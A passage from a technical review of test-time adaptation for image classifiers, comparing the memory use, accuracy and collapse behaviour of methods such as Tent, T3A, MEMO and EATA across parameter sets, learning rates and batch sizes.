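| Gradient passed back through a ReLU | g where the input was positive, otherwise 0 | One bit per value |

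*TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) explains why training fewer parameters saves so little memory on small devices. Activations take up most of the memory, and their size depends little on the number of weights. MobileNetV2-1.4, a network designed for phones, has 4.3 times fewer parameters than ResNet-50, but its activations are only 1.1 times smaller.

Tent can discard the inputs of the convolutions, but it has to keep x̄ at every normalization layer. In ResNet-50, these layers process about 11.1 million values for one 224 by 224 pixel image, which take up 44 MB at 32 bits each. A batch of 64 needs 2.8 GB, about 28 times the size of the network's weights. A full-model update also keeps the convolution inputs, which take up nearly as much memory again. Tent therefore saves about half of the activation memory while training 0.2% of the parameters.

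According to the table, an update of the shifts alone would need almost no stored activations. Cai and colleagues recommend training biases for this reason. With Tent's batch statistics, however, the saving disappears. Both μ and σ depend on every value in the batch, so changing one input changes the standardized value of all the others. The gradient that a normalization layer passes back is

∂H/∂xᵢ = (γ/σ) [gᵢ − mean(g) − x̄ᵢ mean(g x̄)],

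where the means run over all positions and pictures for that channel. The last term contains x̄, so the layer has to keep these values even if γ never changes. With stored statistics, μ and σ are constants and the expression reduces to γgᵢ/σ, which needs no x̄.

A bias-only version of Tent saves memory only if it normalizes with fixed statistics or ignores how the statistics depend on the batch when it computes gradients. Using fixed statistics means giving up re-estimation on each batch, and ignoring the dependence makes the gradient approximate. Layer and group normalization have the same problem because they compute their statistics from the current input.

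Cai and colleagues treat normalization as linear, which is correct only when its statistics are fixed, but their own networks use group normalization, which computes its statistics from each input. For batches of 8 images, they calculate that training the head takes 31 MB and training the head and all biases takes 32 MB. The extra 1 MB is too little to store x̄. An exact backward pass would need closer to the 192 MB they calculate for training the head and the normalization layers.

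### Published memory figures

The same calculations give 391 MB for training the full network, so adapting only the normalization layers and the head uses 51% less memory. These figures are for ordinary fine-tuning with labels, but the choice of loss has little effect on which activations must be stored.

Hu and colleagues used the program from *TinyTL* to calculate the memory needed for test-time adaptation of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The table shows their figures in megabytes, where LAW stands for methods that update all weights. The last column gives Tent's average error at the highest severity when it adapts through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

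| Batch size | No adaptation | Tent | All weights | Tent's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 | 206 | 453 | 99.3% |
| 16 | 154 | 745 | 1,504 | 91.7% |
| 64 | 539 | 2,903 | 5,709 | 67.5% |
| 128 | 1,053 | 5,780 | 11,316 | 67.0% |

Memory use grows linearly with batch size. Tent needs about 26 MB plus 45 MB per picture, and LAW needs 102 MB plus 88 MB per picture. The 45 MB agrees with the count of standardized values above. The fixed 26 MB is the size of the network's weights at 8 bits each, a compression that Cai and colleagues assume for weights that do not change. At a batch size of 64, this assumption changes Tent's total by only 3%.

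*MECTA* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar ratio for Tent on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64, where adaptation took more than five times as much memory as prediction. *EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports 91 MB without adaptation, 1,486 MB for Tent and 3,132 MB for CoTTA on the same type of network. The 91 MB is about the size of the weights alone, so it must leave out the activations used in prediction, which makes the 16-fold ratio between Tent and prediction too high. The comparison between Tent and CoTTA is more informative, and it again shows a saving of about half.

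Halving memory use helps, but it is often not enough for the devices considered in these papers. Hong and colleagues mention a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, with 1 GB of memory, and Tent's default batch of 64 needs almost three times that. A batch of 16 would fit, but in Hu and colleagues' test it gave an error of 91.7%, compared with 82.4% for the unadapted network. With batch normalization, small batches give unreliable statistics, and without resets the harm can accumulate.

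Networks with layer or group normalization can work with very small batches, where the number of trained parameters has a larger effect on memory use. An optimizer with momentum stores a gradient and a running average for each weight it trains. For a ResNet-50 at full precision, these take 204 MB when updating the full model and 0.4 MB with Tent. For a network of similar size processing one image at a time, total memory use would be roughly 390 MB for a full-model update and 150 MB for Tent, a saving of more than 60%.

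### Cheaper ways to adapt

Methods that use less memory show that memory use depends less on how many weights are trained than on how many places in the network have to store activations.

MECTA, a method by Hong and colleagues, updates the same parameters as Tent but stores fewer standardized values. At each step, it does not store values for randomly chosen channels, so the scales of those channels receive no gradient from that batch. It stores nothing for layers whose statistics have barely changed. It also averages the statistics over successive batches, which makes smaller batches usable, and gives the newest batch more weight when the data appear to have shifted. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, MECTA reduced memory use by at least 70% with comparable accuracy.

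Song and colleagues' method, EcoTTA, freezes the original network and attaches four or five small networks to it, each with one normalization layer and one convolution block. At test time, it updates only the small networks, minimizing entropy and penalizing outputs that move away from those of the original network. It uses 438 MB of memory with four small networks and 747 MB with five, compared with 1,486 MB for Tent. In Hu and colleagues' timings, however, EcoTTA took 65.1 seconds per corruption type, about twice as long as Tent.

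Hu and colleagues' own method, FoCTTA, updates a few whole layers of the feature extractor. With batches of 64, it needs 815 MB on the ResNet-50, 72% less than Tent, and in the timing test it took 16.4 seconds, half as long as Tent. A single 3×3 convolution with 128 input and 128 output channels contains 147,456 weights, almost three times as many as all the scales and shifts in ResNet-50. A method can therefore train more weights than Tent and still use less memory. However, FoCTTA uses source data before deployment to choose its layers, and EcoTTA uses it to train its attachments. The fully test-time setting excludes this preparation.

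Two other ways to save memory do not depend on which parameters are updated. A network can discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024), a review of learning on very small devices, lists as a standard technique. Cai and colleagues consider the extra computation too large for such devices. Maharana and colleagues also mention FOA, which adapts without backpropagation and so does not need to store activations for a backward pass.

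### The ratio of parameters to data

The parameter count also gives little reason to think that updating so few parameters protects the model from overfitting, meaning fitting peculiarities of one batch. With a batch of 64 pictures, Tent adjusts 53,120 parameters, or 830 per picture, using a single entropy value from each picture. To first order, the scales and shifts can change in at least 53,056 independent directions without affecting any of the 64 entropies. Even a complete corruption set from ImageNet-C, with 50,000 pictures, provides fewer entropy values than there are parameters. A full-model update has about 400,000 parameters per picture, but in both cases the batch provides far too few entropy values to determine a solution.

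The small number of steps limits overfitting more directly. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters along the average of 64 per-picture gradients, whether there are 53,120 parameters or 25 million. In either case, a small step from a trained model keeps the result close to the original. As noted earlier, Tent works about equally well on pictures it did not adapt to, which is good evidence that its updates are not specific to one batch. But Wang and colleagues did not test this when updating all weights, so we can't tell whether the restriction is responsible.

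The number of parameters does affect how far a step changes the predictions. With learning rate η, one step of plain gradient descent lowers the batch entropy by approximately

η Σ (∂H/∂θ)²,

where the sum runs over all parameters θ that may change. Freeing more parameters can only add to this sum. At the same learning rate, a full-model update therefore changes the predictions more than Tent does, and some of the stability that researchers attribute to the small parameter set may come from its smaller effective step. A fair comparison has to tune the learning rate separately for each set.

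## Updating all weights or the classifier head in convolutional networks

The practice of adapting only scale (γ) and shift (β) goes back to comparisons published in 2020 and 2021. Updating γ and β gave the best result, but updating the full model came within two points of that when the learning rate was low enough. Minimizing entropy by updating the classifier head helped little or not at all, although other ways of changing the head did better.

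### Tent's own comparison

Wang and colleagues tried both alternatives when they introduced Tent. Updating only the last layer could improve the model at first, but further optimization made it worse. Updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model. They don't report the error rates, datasets, learning rates or number of steps for these runs, so readers can't tell how badly the full-model update failed.

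Wang and colleagues state that all their test-time methods re-estimate the normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, this step alone brings an improvement of more than 23 points. If their full-model runs included it and used CIFAR-10-C, the gradient updates must have erased that improvement. Such a large loss suggests collapse, which too high a learning rate can cause no matter which parameters are updated.

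### A comparison with figures

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, reported results for all three parameter sets. They adapted an ordinary ResNet-50 to the four corruption types that ImageNet-C holds out from its 15 test types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. They re-estimated the normalization statistics in every run. The table gives the mCE after adaptation with two losses at two learning rates. The mCE was 69.5% without adaptation and 60.2% with re-estimated statistics alone.

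| Parameters updated | Entropy, rate 0.0001 | Entropy, rate 0.001 | Robust pseudo-labels, rate 0.0001 | Robust pseudo-labels, rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift | 51.0% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 48.9% |
| All weights | 51.3% | 60.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Classifier head | 60.2% | 60.9% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The head's 9-point gain over the unadapted network comes entirely from the new statistics. Training the head added nothing, and in one case it made the result slightly worse.

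Updating the full model works much better than updating only the classifier head. Updating only scale and shift works better still, beating the full-model update by 1.3 points under entropy minimization and 1.6 points under robust pseudo-labelling when each set of parameters uses its better learning rate. These gaps are larger than the chance variation between runs of the scale-and-shift update, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.04 points over three runs. Rusak and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the other sets of parameters.

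At the lower rate, the full-model update matches scale and shift under entropy and is 2.4 points ahead under robust pseudo-labelling. Scale and shift trail there because they learn slowly at this rate. Their mCE under robust pseudo-labelling fell from 57.4% after the first pass through the data to 52.9% after the fifth, and was still falling. At the higher rate, the full-model update loses everything it had gained under entropy.

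Updating only scale and shift also fails when the learning rate is high enough. At a rate of 0.01, entropy minimization over γ and β gave an mCE of 72.5% after one pass. After five passes the mCE was 131.2%, which is worse than AlexNet. Both sets of parameters therefore work over some range of learning rates, and that range seems to be lower for the full model, as the first-order estimate in the previous section predicts.

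The full-model update did best at a learning rate of 0.0001, the lowest that Rusak and colleagues tried on this network, so a lower rate might have narrowed or closed the gap. For scale and shift, by contrast, they tried rates both above and below the best one.

### Robust pseudo-labelling and the choice of settings

Ordinary pseudo-labelling minimizes the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability of the class that serves as the label. Rusak and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a loss that earlier researchers had designed for training data with some wrong labels:

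ℓ = (1 − p^q)/q, with q = 0.8.

As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient with respect to the score of the labelled class shows the difference:

cross-entropy: −(1 − p)

robust loss: −p^q (1 − p)

The additional factor p^q reduces the influence of uncertain labels. With cross-entropy, a label with probability 0.2 produces a gradient of 0.80, eight times the 0.10 produced by a label with probability 0.9. With the robust loss, the gradients are 0.22 and 0.09, so the uncertain label has only 2.4 times as much influence.

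Updating the labels more often also lowers the error. In an experiment on the same four corruptions, ordinary pseudo-labelling gave an mCE of 53.8% when the labels changed once per pass and 50.2% when they changed after every step. The robust loss was less sensitive, with 49.7% and 49.2%. When the labels change at every step, the robust loss therefore lowers mCE by about one point.

The robust loss also works better with longer adaptation. At a learning rate of 0.001, entropy minimization over γ and β reached its best mCE, 50.0%, after one pass and worsened to 53.5% by the fifth, while robust pseudo-labelling kept improving, from 51.1% to 48.9%. This may be because entropy minimization keeps changing the model long after it has become confident. With two classes and a prediction that is already 99% certain, the entropy gradient is still at 20% of its maximum, while the robust gradient has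 fallen to 3%. Rusak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They used the true labels of the four corruptions to choose the learning rate and the number of passes, then kept these settings for all other data. The fully test-time setting has no such labels, but an engineer who still has labelled pictures could corrupt some before deployment and choose settings the same way.

These settings can matter more than which parameters are updated. On the 15 test corruptions, entropy minimization over γ and β reached an mCE of 51.6% with the tuned settings, compared with 53.5% in Wang and colleagues' run of Tent. Rusak and colleagues attribute this 1.9-point gap to tuning. It is larger than either gap between updating only scale and shift and updating the full model.

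The difference was larger still on ImageNet-D, a collection of clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches and photographs. Its error is normalized by AlexNet's, like the mCE. With the settings chosen on the four corruptions, entropy minimization over γ and β reduced the ResNet-50's error from 88.2% to 77.3%. When Rusak and colleagues instead chose the settings for each style of picture using the other styles, the error was 82.4%, worse than the 80.2% from new normalization statistics alone.

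After the ResNet-50 comparison, they adapted only γ and β in their larger networks, citing accuracy and efficiency. Their record results on ImageNet-C therefore show that updating scale and shift works well in those networks, but not that it works better than updating all weights. The comparison covers only one architecture and four corruptions.

### Why the two studies disagree about full-model updates

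Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights never helped, but in the later study, doing so with the same entropy loss reduced the mCE from 69.5% to 51.3%. The robust loss cannot explain the disagreement, because the entropy loss was enough to reduce the error at the low learning rate. The robust loss did make the full-model update less sensitive to the learning rate. Raising the rate tenfold increased the mCE by 1.0 points under robust pseudo-labelling and 8.9 points under entropy.

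The learning rate explains more, but the published figures do not reproduce Tent's result. Even at the higher rate, entropy minimization over all weights ended at 60.2%, well below the unadapted 69.5%. An even higher rate or more passes might have brought it above 69.5%, as an even higher rate did for scale and shift. Rusak and colleagues publish pass-by-pass results only for scale and shift, and do not say how many passes the full-model runs took.

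The optimizer is another possible cause, which neither study tested. Rusak and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which changes a weight in proportion to its gradient. On CIFAR, Wang and colleagues used Adam, which, as calculated earlier, can move a parameter by about 0.08 in one pass through the test set, even when its gradient is small. That is a small change for a scale near 1. But for a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels, a common initialization gives the weights a standard deviation of √(2/576), or about 0.06, so the same movement can exceed the typical size of a weight.

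Wang and colleagues' statement that updating the full model never helped is weak evidence about full-model updating in general, because they do not say whether they tried a lower learning rate for it. If they gave the full model the same settings as Tent on CIFAR, its failure would be unsurprising. The later figures are a better guide.

Both studies also included the head when they updated all weights. The head's parameters act directly on the class scores, so the comparisons cannot separate the effects of adapting the convolutions and adapting the head. On VisDA-C, a benchmark with a larger shift, Wang and colleagues obtained a lower error by updating everything except the head.

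### What entropy minimization does to the head

The head computes a score for each class k from the feature vector h of a picture:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k.

It has a separate weight vector w_k and bias b_k for every class. The gradient at the scores, derived earlier, gives the gradient at the weights:

∂H/∂w_k = −p_k (log p_k + H) h.

A descent step moves the class weights w_k towards the features h if class k has a probability above e^(−H), and away from h if the probability is below it. Updating the head doesn't change the features, so if a corruption has given two images of different classes the same features, no update of the head can separate them, though a change in earlier layers might.

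Fixed features still leave room for a better boundary between the classes, but entropy can fall without one. Suppose every weight and bias in the head grows by a common factor c. All scores then grow by c, and at c = 1

dH/dc = −Σ p_k (z_k − z̄)², where z̄ = Σ p_k z_k.

The sum is the variance of the scores under the predicted probabilities, so the derivative is never positive. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83, and doubling them reduces it to 0.44 without changing the predicted class. Different images in a batch may push the boundary between two classes in opposite directions, but scaling up the scores lowers the entropy for all of them.

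The scales in the last normalization layer can enlarge the scores much as the classifier head can. But Tent also adjusts the channels in earlier layers, where it can change which features reach the head.

Each class k has its own weight vector w_k, which creates another problem. In a standard ResNet, the features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and neither is the dot product h · h′ of two pictures' features. Moving w_k towards one picture's features therefore cannot lower the score of class k for any other picture, and usually raises it. If the model assigns most of a batch to one class, the update raises that class's score for nearly every picture.

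A head with two features and two classes illustrates this. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the two weight vectors, v = w₁ − w₂, which starts at (1, −1). The head assigns a picture with feature vector h to the first class if v · h is positive. Pictures of type A have features (1, 0.5) and belong to the first class. Pictures of type B have features (0.5, 1) and belong to the second. A borderline picture has features (0.70, 0.75). The learning rate is 1, which is exaggerated.

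| | v after one step | v · h for type A | v · h for type B | v · h for the borderline picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | (1, −1) | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Batch with equal numbers of A and B | (1.06, −1.06) | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.05 |
| Batch with nine A and one B | (1.20, −0.92) | 0.74 | −0.32 | 0.15 |

The balanced batch only makes the scores larger. The unbalanced batch moves the borderline picture into the majority class and makes the model less certain about type B. After enough such batches, type B would change class too.

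Updating the shift β similarly favored the majority in the earlier one-channel example. In a real network, however, one channel's shift affects the scores of all 1,000 classes through the frozen head weights, so it is hard to raise a single class's score by changing shifts. Updating the head can raise that score directly, because each class has its own 2,049 parameters there.

This account fits the early improvement and later decline that Wang and colleagues saw. The first steps may move boundaries away from dense groups of images, while later steps may increasingly enlarge the scores and favour common predictions. Neither their paper nor the later study reports how often each class was predicted after a head update, which would test the explanation directly. The failure of head updates to improve results in the ResNet-50 experiment may have a simpler cause. The published results cover only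 the two lowest learning rates, at which the head may hardly have changed.

### Replacing the head with class prototypes

It is possible to adapt the head without following the entropy gradient. Iwasawa and Matsuo, in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, proposed such a method at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Their method, T3A, treats each weight vector of the head as a template for its class and replaces it with an average of features from the test pictures:

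1. For each class, the method starts a support set that contains the original weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. The frozen network computes the features of each new picture, and the original head predicts its class. The method scales the features to length 1 and adds them to the support set of that class.
3. In each support set, it keeps the M entries with the lowest prediction entropy and discards the rest.
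4. It averages each set to obtain a prototype c_k, and assigns the picture to the class with the largest h · c_k.

(The paper's formula for the third step refers to the M-th largest entropy. Taken literally, this would keep nearly everything, but the text describes M as the number of entries to keep.)

Suppose the original templates of two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shift has moved pictures of the first class towards (0.8, 0.6). The original head classifies a first-class picture at (0.8, 0.6) correctly, but assigns one at (0.700, 0.714) to the second class. Once the first support set contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), its prototype is (0.9, 0.3). The second set contains (0, 1), another typical picture at (0, 1) and, because of the wrong label, the new picture. Its prototype is (0.23, 0.90). The new picture then scores 0.84 for the first class and 0.81 for the second, so the method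 corrects the prediction even though the picture entered the wrong set.

T3A avoids the two problems of the entropy gradient. Its prototypes are averages of vectors of length 1, so they cannot be longer than 1, and a class does not get a longer prototype just because it has more predictions. The labels always come from the original head, so an adapted prediction never becomes the label for a later picture. Systematic mistakes of the original head still enter the support sets, however, and selecting by entropy removes them only if the model was unsure about them.

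### Prototypes, entropy and pseudo-labels compared

Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A in domain generalization, where a network trains on several kinds of pictures and then classifies a kind it has not seen. They used four benchmarks: VLCS, which combines photographs from four datasets; PACS, with art, cartoons, photographs and sketches; OfficeHome, with 65 classes of objects in four styles; and TerraIncognita, with photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at four locations.

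Their first comparison used a ResNet-50 without batch normalization. Average accuracy was 68.6% before adaptation and 70.1% with T3A. Entropy minimization over the head reduced it to 67.6%, with a loss on every benchmark. They also inserted a single batch-normalization layer before the head and adapted its statistics, scales and shifts. This reduced average accuracy to 66.2%, mainly because accuracy on VLCS fell from 77.7% to 68.2%. The result is a poor test of Tent because the inserted layer also standardizes features that the head had always received in their original form, but it shows that adapting a small set of scales and shifts does not guarantee stability.

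A second comparison used networks that kept their batch normalization, so Tent could run as designed. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| New statistics only | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| Tent: new statistics, entropy over all scales and shifts | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Entropy over the head | 61.8% | 66.4% |
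| Pseudo-labels over the head | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Pseudo-labels over all weights | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| T3A | 64.6% | 68.5% |

Three rows show methods that adapt the head, and their accuracies differ by up to 2.8 points. Entropy minimization lowers accuracy, while T3A raises it slightly. Pseudo-labelling, which here uses only predictions with a probability above 90%, leaves it almost unchanged. The effect of adapting the head evidently depends on how the method updates it.

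Pseudo-labelling does far worse when it updates the whole network instead of the head, but in the ResNet-50 experiment on corrupted images, updating the full model worked much better than updating the head under both losses. No single ranking of parameter sets holds across these experiments, which differ in their data, form of pseudo-labelling and learning rates.

The head and full-model runs may also differ in their normalization statistics. On TerraIncognita, new statistics alone reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 41.7% to 36.4%, yet pseudo-labelling over the head reached 43.1%, so the head runs apparently kept the stored statistics. If the full-model runs used new ones, part of their lost accuracy comes from the statistics rather than from updating more weights. The same problem affects the comparison with Tent, which gained 1.1 and 1.5 points over new statistics alone but had to offset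 the accuracy lost to those statistics.

T3A's lead over Tent is small and uneven. With the ResNet-50, Tent beat T3A on PACS, 87.0% to 85.1%, but lost on the other three benchmarks. On TerraIncognita, T3A was worse than no adaptation with either network. The lead also came partly from how Iwasawa and Matsuo chose the settings. They selected the learning rate and number of steps using the kinds of pictures the network had trained on, where adaptation has little to correct. When they used labelled pictures of the new kind, Tent's results were comparable to T3A's. T3A has the practical advantage of a single setting, M, and no learning rate. In a separate test on ten networks, including some vision transformers, T3A raised average accuracy for every network, by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

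To test how much the head could contribute, Iwasawa and Matsuo fine-tuned parts of a network with the true labels of the new pictures. On VLCS, fine-tuning the head alone raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, while fine-tuning the entire network raised it to 84.7%. The head can therefore express most of the correction that this shift requires. T3A does not explicitly minimize entropy, but it reduced the entropy of the predictions and improved accuracy on VLCS with all ten networks, although only by 0.8 to 3.9 points. These results show that the head can learn useful corrections and that lower entropy can accompany better predictions. Head updates may therefore fail in Tent because of the combination of the head and the entropy gradient, rather than either one alone.

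## What happens when updates accumulate over a long test stream

Wang and colleagues restricted Tent to scales and shifts partly because they feared that updating the full model would make it drift from what it had learned. Drift takes time, so short tests can miss it. In longer tests, models have collapsed almost at once when all their parameters were updated, but models that update only scales and shifts also collapse if the steps are large or numerous enough.

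Maharana and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage. In error accumulation, mistakes in early updates make later predictions worse, and those predictions drive further updates, so accuracy falls on the test stream. In catastrophic forgetting, the model loses abilities it had before deployment, so accuracy falls on images like those in the source data.

### How a wrong prediction strengthens itself

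Take two classes, and let z be the first class's score minus the second's, so that the sign of z decides the prediction. If p is the probability of the first class, the entropy gradient at z is −p(1 − p)z, as derived earlier. One step on a picture x with learning rate η therefore changes the score z′ of any picture x′ by about

Δz′ = η p(1 − p) z K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ (∂z/∂θ)(∂z′/∂θ)

and the sum runs over all parameters θ that may change. For the picture itself, K is a sum of squares, so z moves away from zero whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose the model gives a wrong class a probability of 60%, and ηK equals 1. After ten steps on this picture the probability is 90%.

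The same step also affects predictions on other pictures. K(x, x′) is positive when the same weight changes raise both scores, which is likely for similar pictures. An update on a wrong prediction then moves similar pictures towards the wrong class, and updates on those pictures move others in later batches. Correct predictions spread in the same way, so adaptation helps as long as their effect outweighs that of the wrong ones.

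Updating more weights adds squared terms to K, so the loop runs faster at the same learning rate. With ηK at 0.1 instead of 1, going from 60% to 90% takes nearly a hundred steps. A lower learning rate can offset the extra speed, but a full-model update can still overwrite the patterns that the channels detect. Tent keeps those patterns and changes only their strength and threshold.

Tent can still reach a collapsed state. Raising the last normalization layer's shifts in the channels that the head associates with one class adds roughly the same amount to that class's score for every image. If the amount is large enough, the network assigns every image to that class with near certainty, and the entropy is close to zero.

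Rusak and colleagues prove a stability result for entropy minimization in a linear classifier, considering only two pictures, but it concerns a different failure. It rules out a decline of all scores to zero, which would make every prediction uniform, and does not rule out confident predictions of a single class. Their measurements show confidence growing faster than accuracy. In a ResNet-50 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the average gap between the two rose from 2.9 to 18.7 percentage points after adaptation. (They print identical figures for entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labelling, so one set may be a copying error.)

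### Updating all weights without a reset

The clearest collapse of a full-model update comes from an experiment with MEMO, which Marvin Zhang, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn proposed in 2021. MEMO adapts to one picture at a time. It makes randomly altered copies of the picture, averages the predicted probabilities over the copies and minimizes the entropy of the average. This entropy is low only when the predictions for the copies agree. If one copy gives (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.01, 0.99), each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has the maximum of 0.69. MEMO normally updates all weights, classifies the picture and then restores the original model.

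In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran MEMO with and without this reset, and froze different parts of the network. They used 32 copies of each image and the highest corruption severity. Without adaptation, accuracy was 67.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on ImageNet-C.

| Weights updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, no reset | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, no reset |
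|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First two layers | 69.0% | 75.5% | – | – |
| First block of layers | – | – | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Classifier head | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Updating all parameters gave the best result on both benchmarks when the model was reset, but without resets it gained little on CIFAR-10-C and collapsed to 1.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C streams had only 2,000 images per corruption, so the model got about 36 of them right. The unadapted model would get that many right in fewer than 80 images, so the damage must have set in very early.

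This collapse is partly due to step size. For ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues reused the learning rate from the original MEMO experiments, which reset the model after every image, and did not tune it for continuous updating. On CIFAR-10-C they did tune the learning rate, number of steps and weight decay, using 1,000 corrupted images. Updating the full model then gave higher accuracy than not adapting, but 5.8 points lower than updating the first two layers. The difference was largest under noise. With Gaussian noise, accuracy was 51.6% before adaptation, 51.5% after updating the full model and 68.1% after updating the first layer.

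Accumulated updates can also help. When updating the first two layers on CIFAR-10-C, keeping each update instead of discarding it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.5%. On ImageNet-C, updating the first block improved on the unadapted network under all 14 corruptions.

These results support restricting the update, but not specifically to scale and shift. The early layers that did well contain ordinary weights, which mix channels. Lee and colleagues also tried freezing layers under Tent, but did not get the results they expected and dropped the experiment. The head, another small set of weights, stayed stable, but updating it had no effect.

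### Why freezing the right weights preserves knowledge

Lee and colleagues first found the advantage of early layers when training with labels. They fine-tuned a network on 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10-C and measured its accuracy on other corrupted images. Updating only the first block gave 82.8% accuracy, the best of any single block, compared with 79.9% for updating the entire network. The best block depended on the type of shift. A middle block did best when the target contained new subtypes of the same classes, and the last layer did best when the relation between features and labels changed.

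They tested this more directly by adding noise to the weights of one block at a time and then retraining different parts of the network. With noise in the first block, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining the last layer. With noise in the second or third block, retraining the whole network came within a point of retraining the damaged block. Freezing the undamaged weights therefore helped noticeably only when the noise was in the first block.

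They also prove that updating the first layer can beat updating both layers of a two-layer network. The part of the proof about updating both layers uses a linear network with one hidden unit,

f(x) = v (b · x),

where b is the first layer and v, a single number, is the second. The proof assumes that the network starts with no error on the source data. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and half vary in directions that never occurred in it. The labelled target examples cover all the new directions but not all the old ones. Training minimizes the squared error in infinitely small gradient steps.

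To illustrate the argument with three inputs, let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, and let the source data vary only in x₁ and x₂. Training on this data might leave v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0.5), where the 0.5 is left over from the random starting weights. The two target examples are (1, 0, 0), with answer 1, and (0, 0, 1), with answer 2.

1. If only b may change, it becomes (1, 1, 2). The network is now right everywhere, including on x₂, which neither example involved.
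2. If v may change too, the gradient steps keep v² − ‖b‖² constant, so v has to grow along with b. Training ends at v = 1.45 and b = (0.69, 1, 1.38). This fits both examples, but the prediction for (0, 1, 0) has risen from 1 to 1.45, although the correct answer is still 1.

Changing v changes the answer in every direction, but the examples can correct b only in the directions they cover. By the theorem, there is a shift for which this happens with probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem does not show that this is typical, and it does not involve entropy or missing labels.

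The theorem does not support updating a small set of parameters just because it is small. In this network, the first layer contains all the weights but one, so the entire advantage comes from freezing a single weight. A scale γ on the hidden unit would multiply b · x just as v does. Updating γ alone would not fit both examples, because one requires γ = 1 and the other γ = 4.

### Collapse with scale and shift alone

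In *AcTTA*, a paper on adapting activation functions, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) measured how Tent's error depends on learning rate and batch size. They used a 40-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100-C at the highest corruption severity. Random guessing on this dataset gives an error of 99%.

| Learning rate | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57.37% | 41.54% | 38.93% | 38.61% |
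| 0.001 | 87.80% | 40.10% | 35.62% | 35.25% |
| 0.005 | 97.61% | 81.49% | 43.47% | 38.46% |
| 0.01 | 98.51% | 94.41% | 73.28% | 51.57% |

The parameter set is the same in every cell, yet the error ranges from 35.25% to nearly the rate of random guessing. Small batches give unreliable statistics and also lead to more updates, since 10,000 images make 2,500 batches of 4 but only 79 batches of 128.

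If the runs used the Adam optimizer, as Wang and colleagues did on CIFAR, the learning rate times the number of steps again roughly limits how far each parameter can move. Over 10,000 pictures, a scale or shift can move by more than 1.5 in the six cells with an error above 70%, and by less than 0.8 in the other ten. The relation is not exact, since a batch of 4 at the lowest rate has an error of 57.37% although its parameters can move by only 0.25. This suggests that poor statistics are the main cause there.

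The same calculation helps explain why Tent did not collapse in an experiment reported in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. The experiment used a stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C, in which six corruptions at the highest severity followed one another without a reset. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% on the first encounter and 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. At a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter can move only about 0.26 in 256 steps. The experiment shows that Tent can keep working when the corruption changes, but it is too short to show that Tent would keep working over months of use.

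Larger batches do not always help Tent. In the same paper's batch-size test, Tent's average accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. When only the normalization statistics were updated, accuracy kept rising with batch size. The paper suggests that larger batches improve the statistics but give Tent fewer updates.

Rusak and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same images also eventually cause collapse, with both entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labelling. They then measured forgetting after adapting a ResNet-50 to each corruption separately. Before testing on clean ImageNet images, they corrected the normalization statistics, so that any loss of accuracy came from γ and β, which make up 0.2% of the weights. Accuracy was 74.2% without adaptation and 74.3% after entropy minimization on mildly corrupted images. After adaptation to the most severe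 corruptions, it averaged 68.0% with entropy minimization and 69.8% with robust pseudo-labelling.

### Safeguards for a restricted and for a full update

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduces EATA, which tries to prevent such damage by changing the loss while updating the same parameters as Tent. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), EATA gives each picture a weight that determines whether it takes part in the update. It excludes pictures with high entropy, because their predictions are often wrong, and pictures whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier predictions, because they add little information.

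EATA also adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters θ°:

λ Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ°)².

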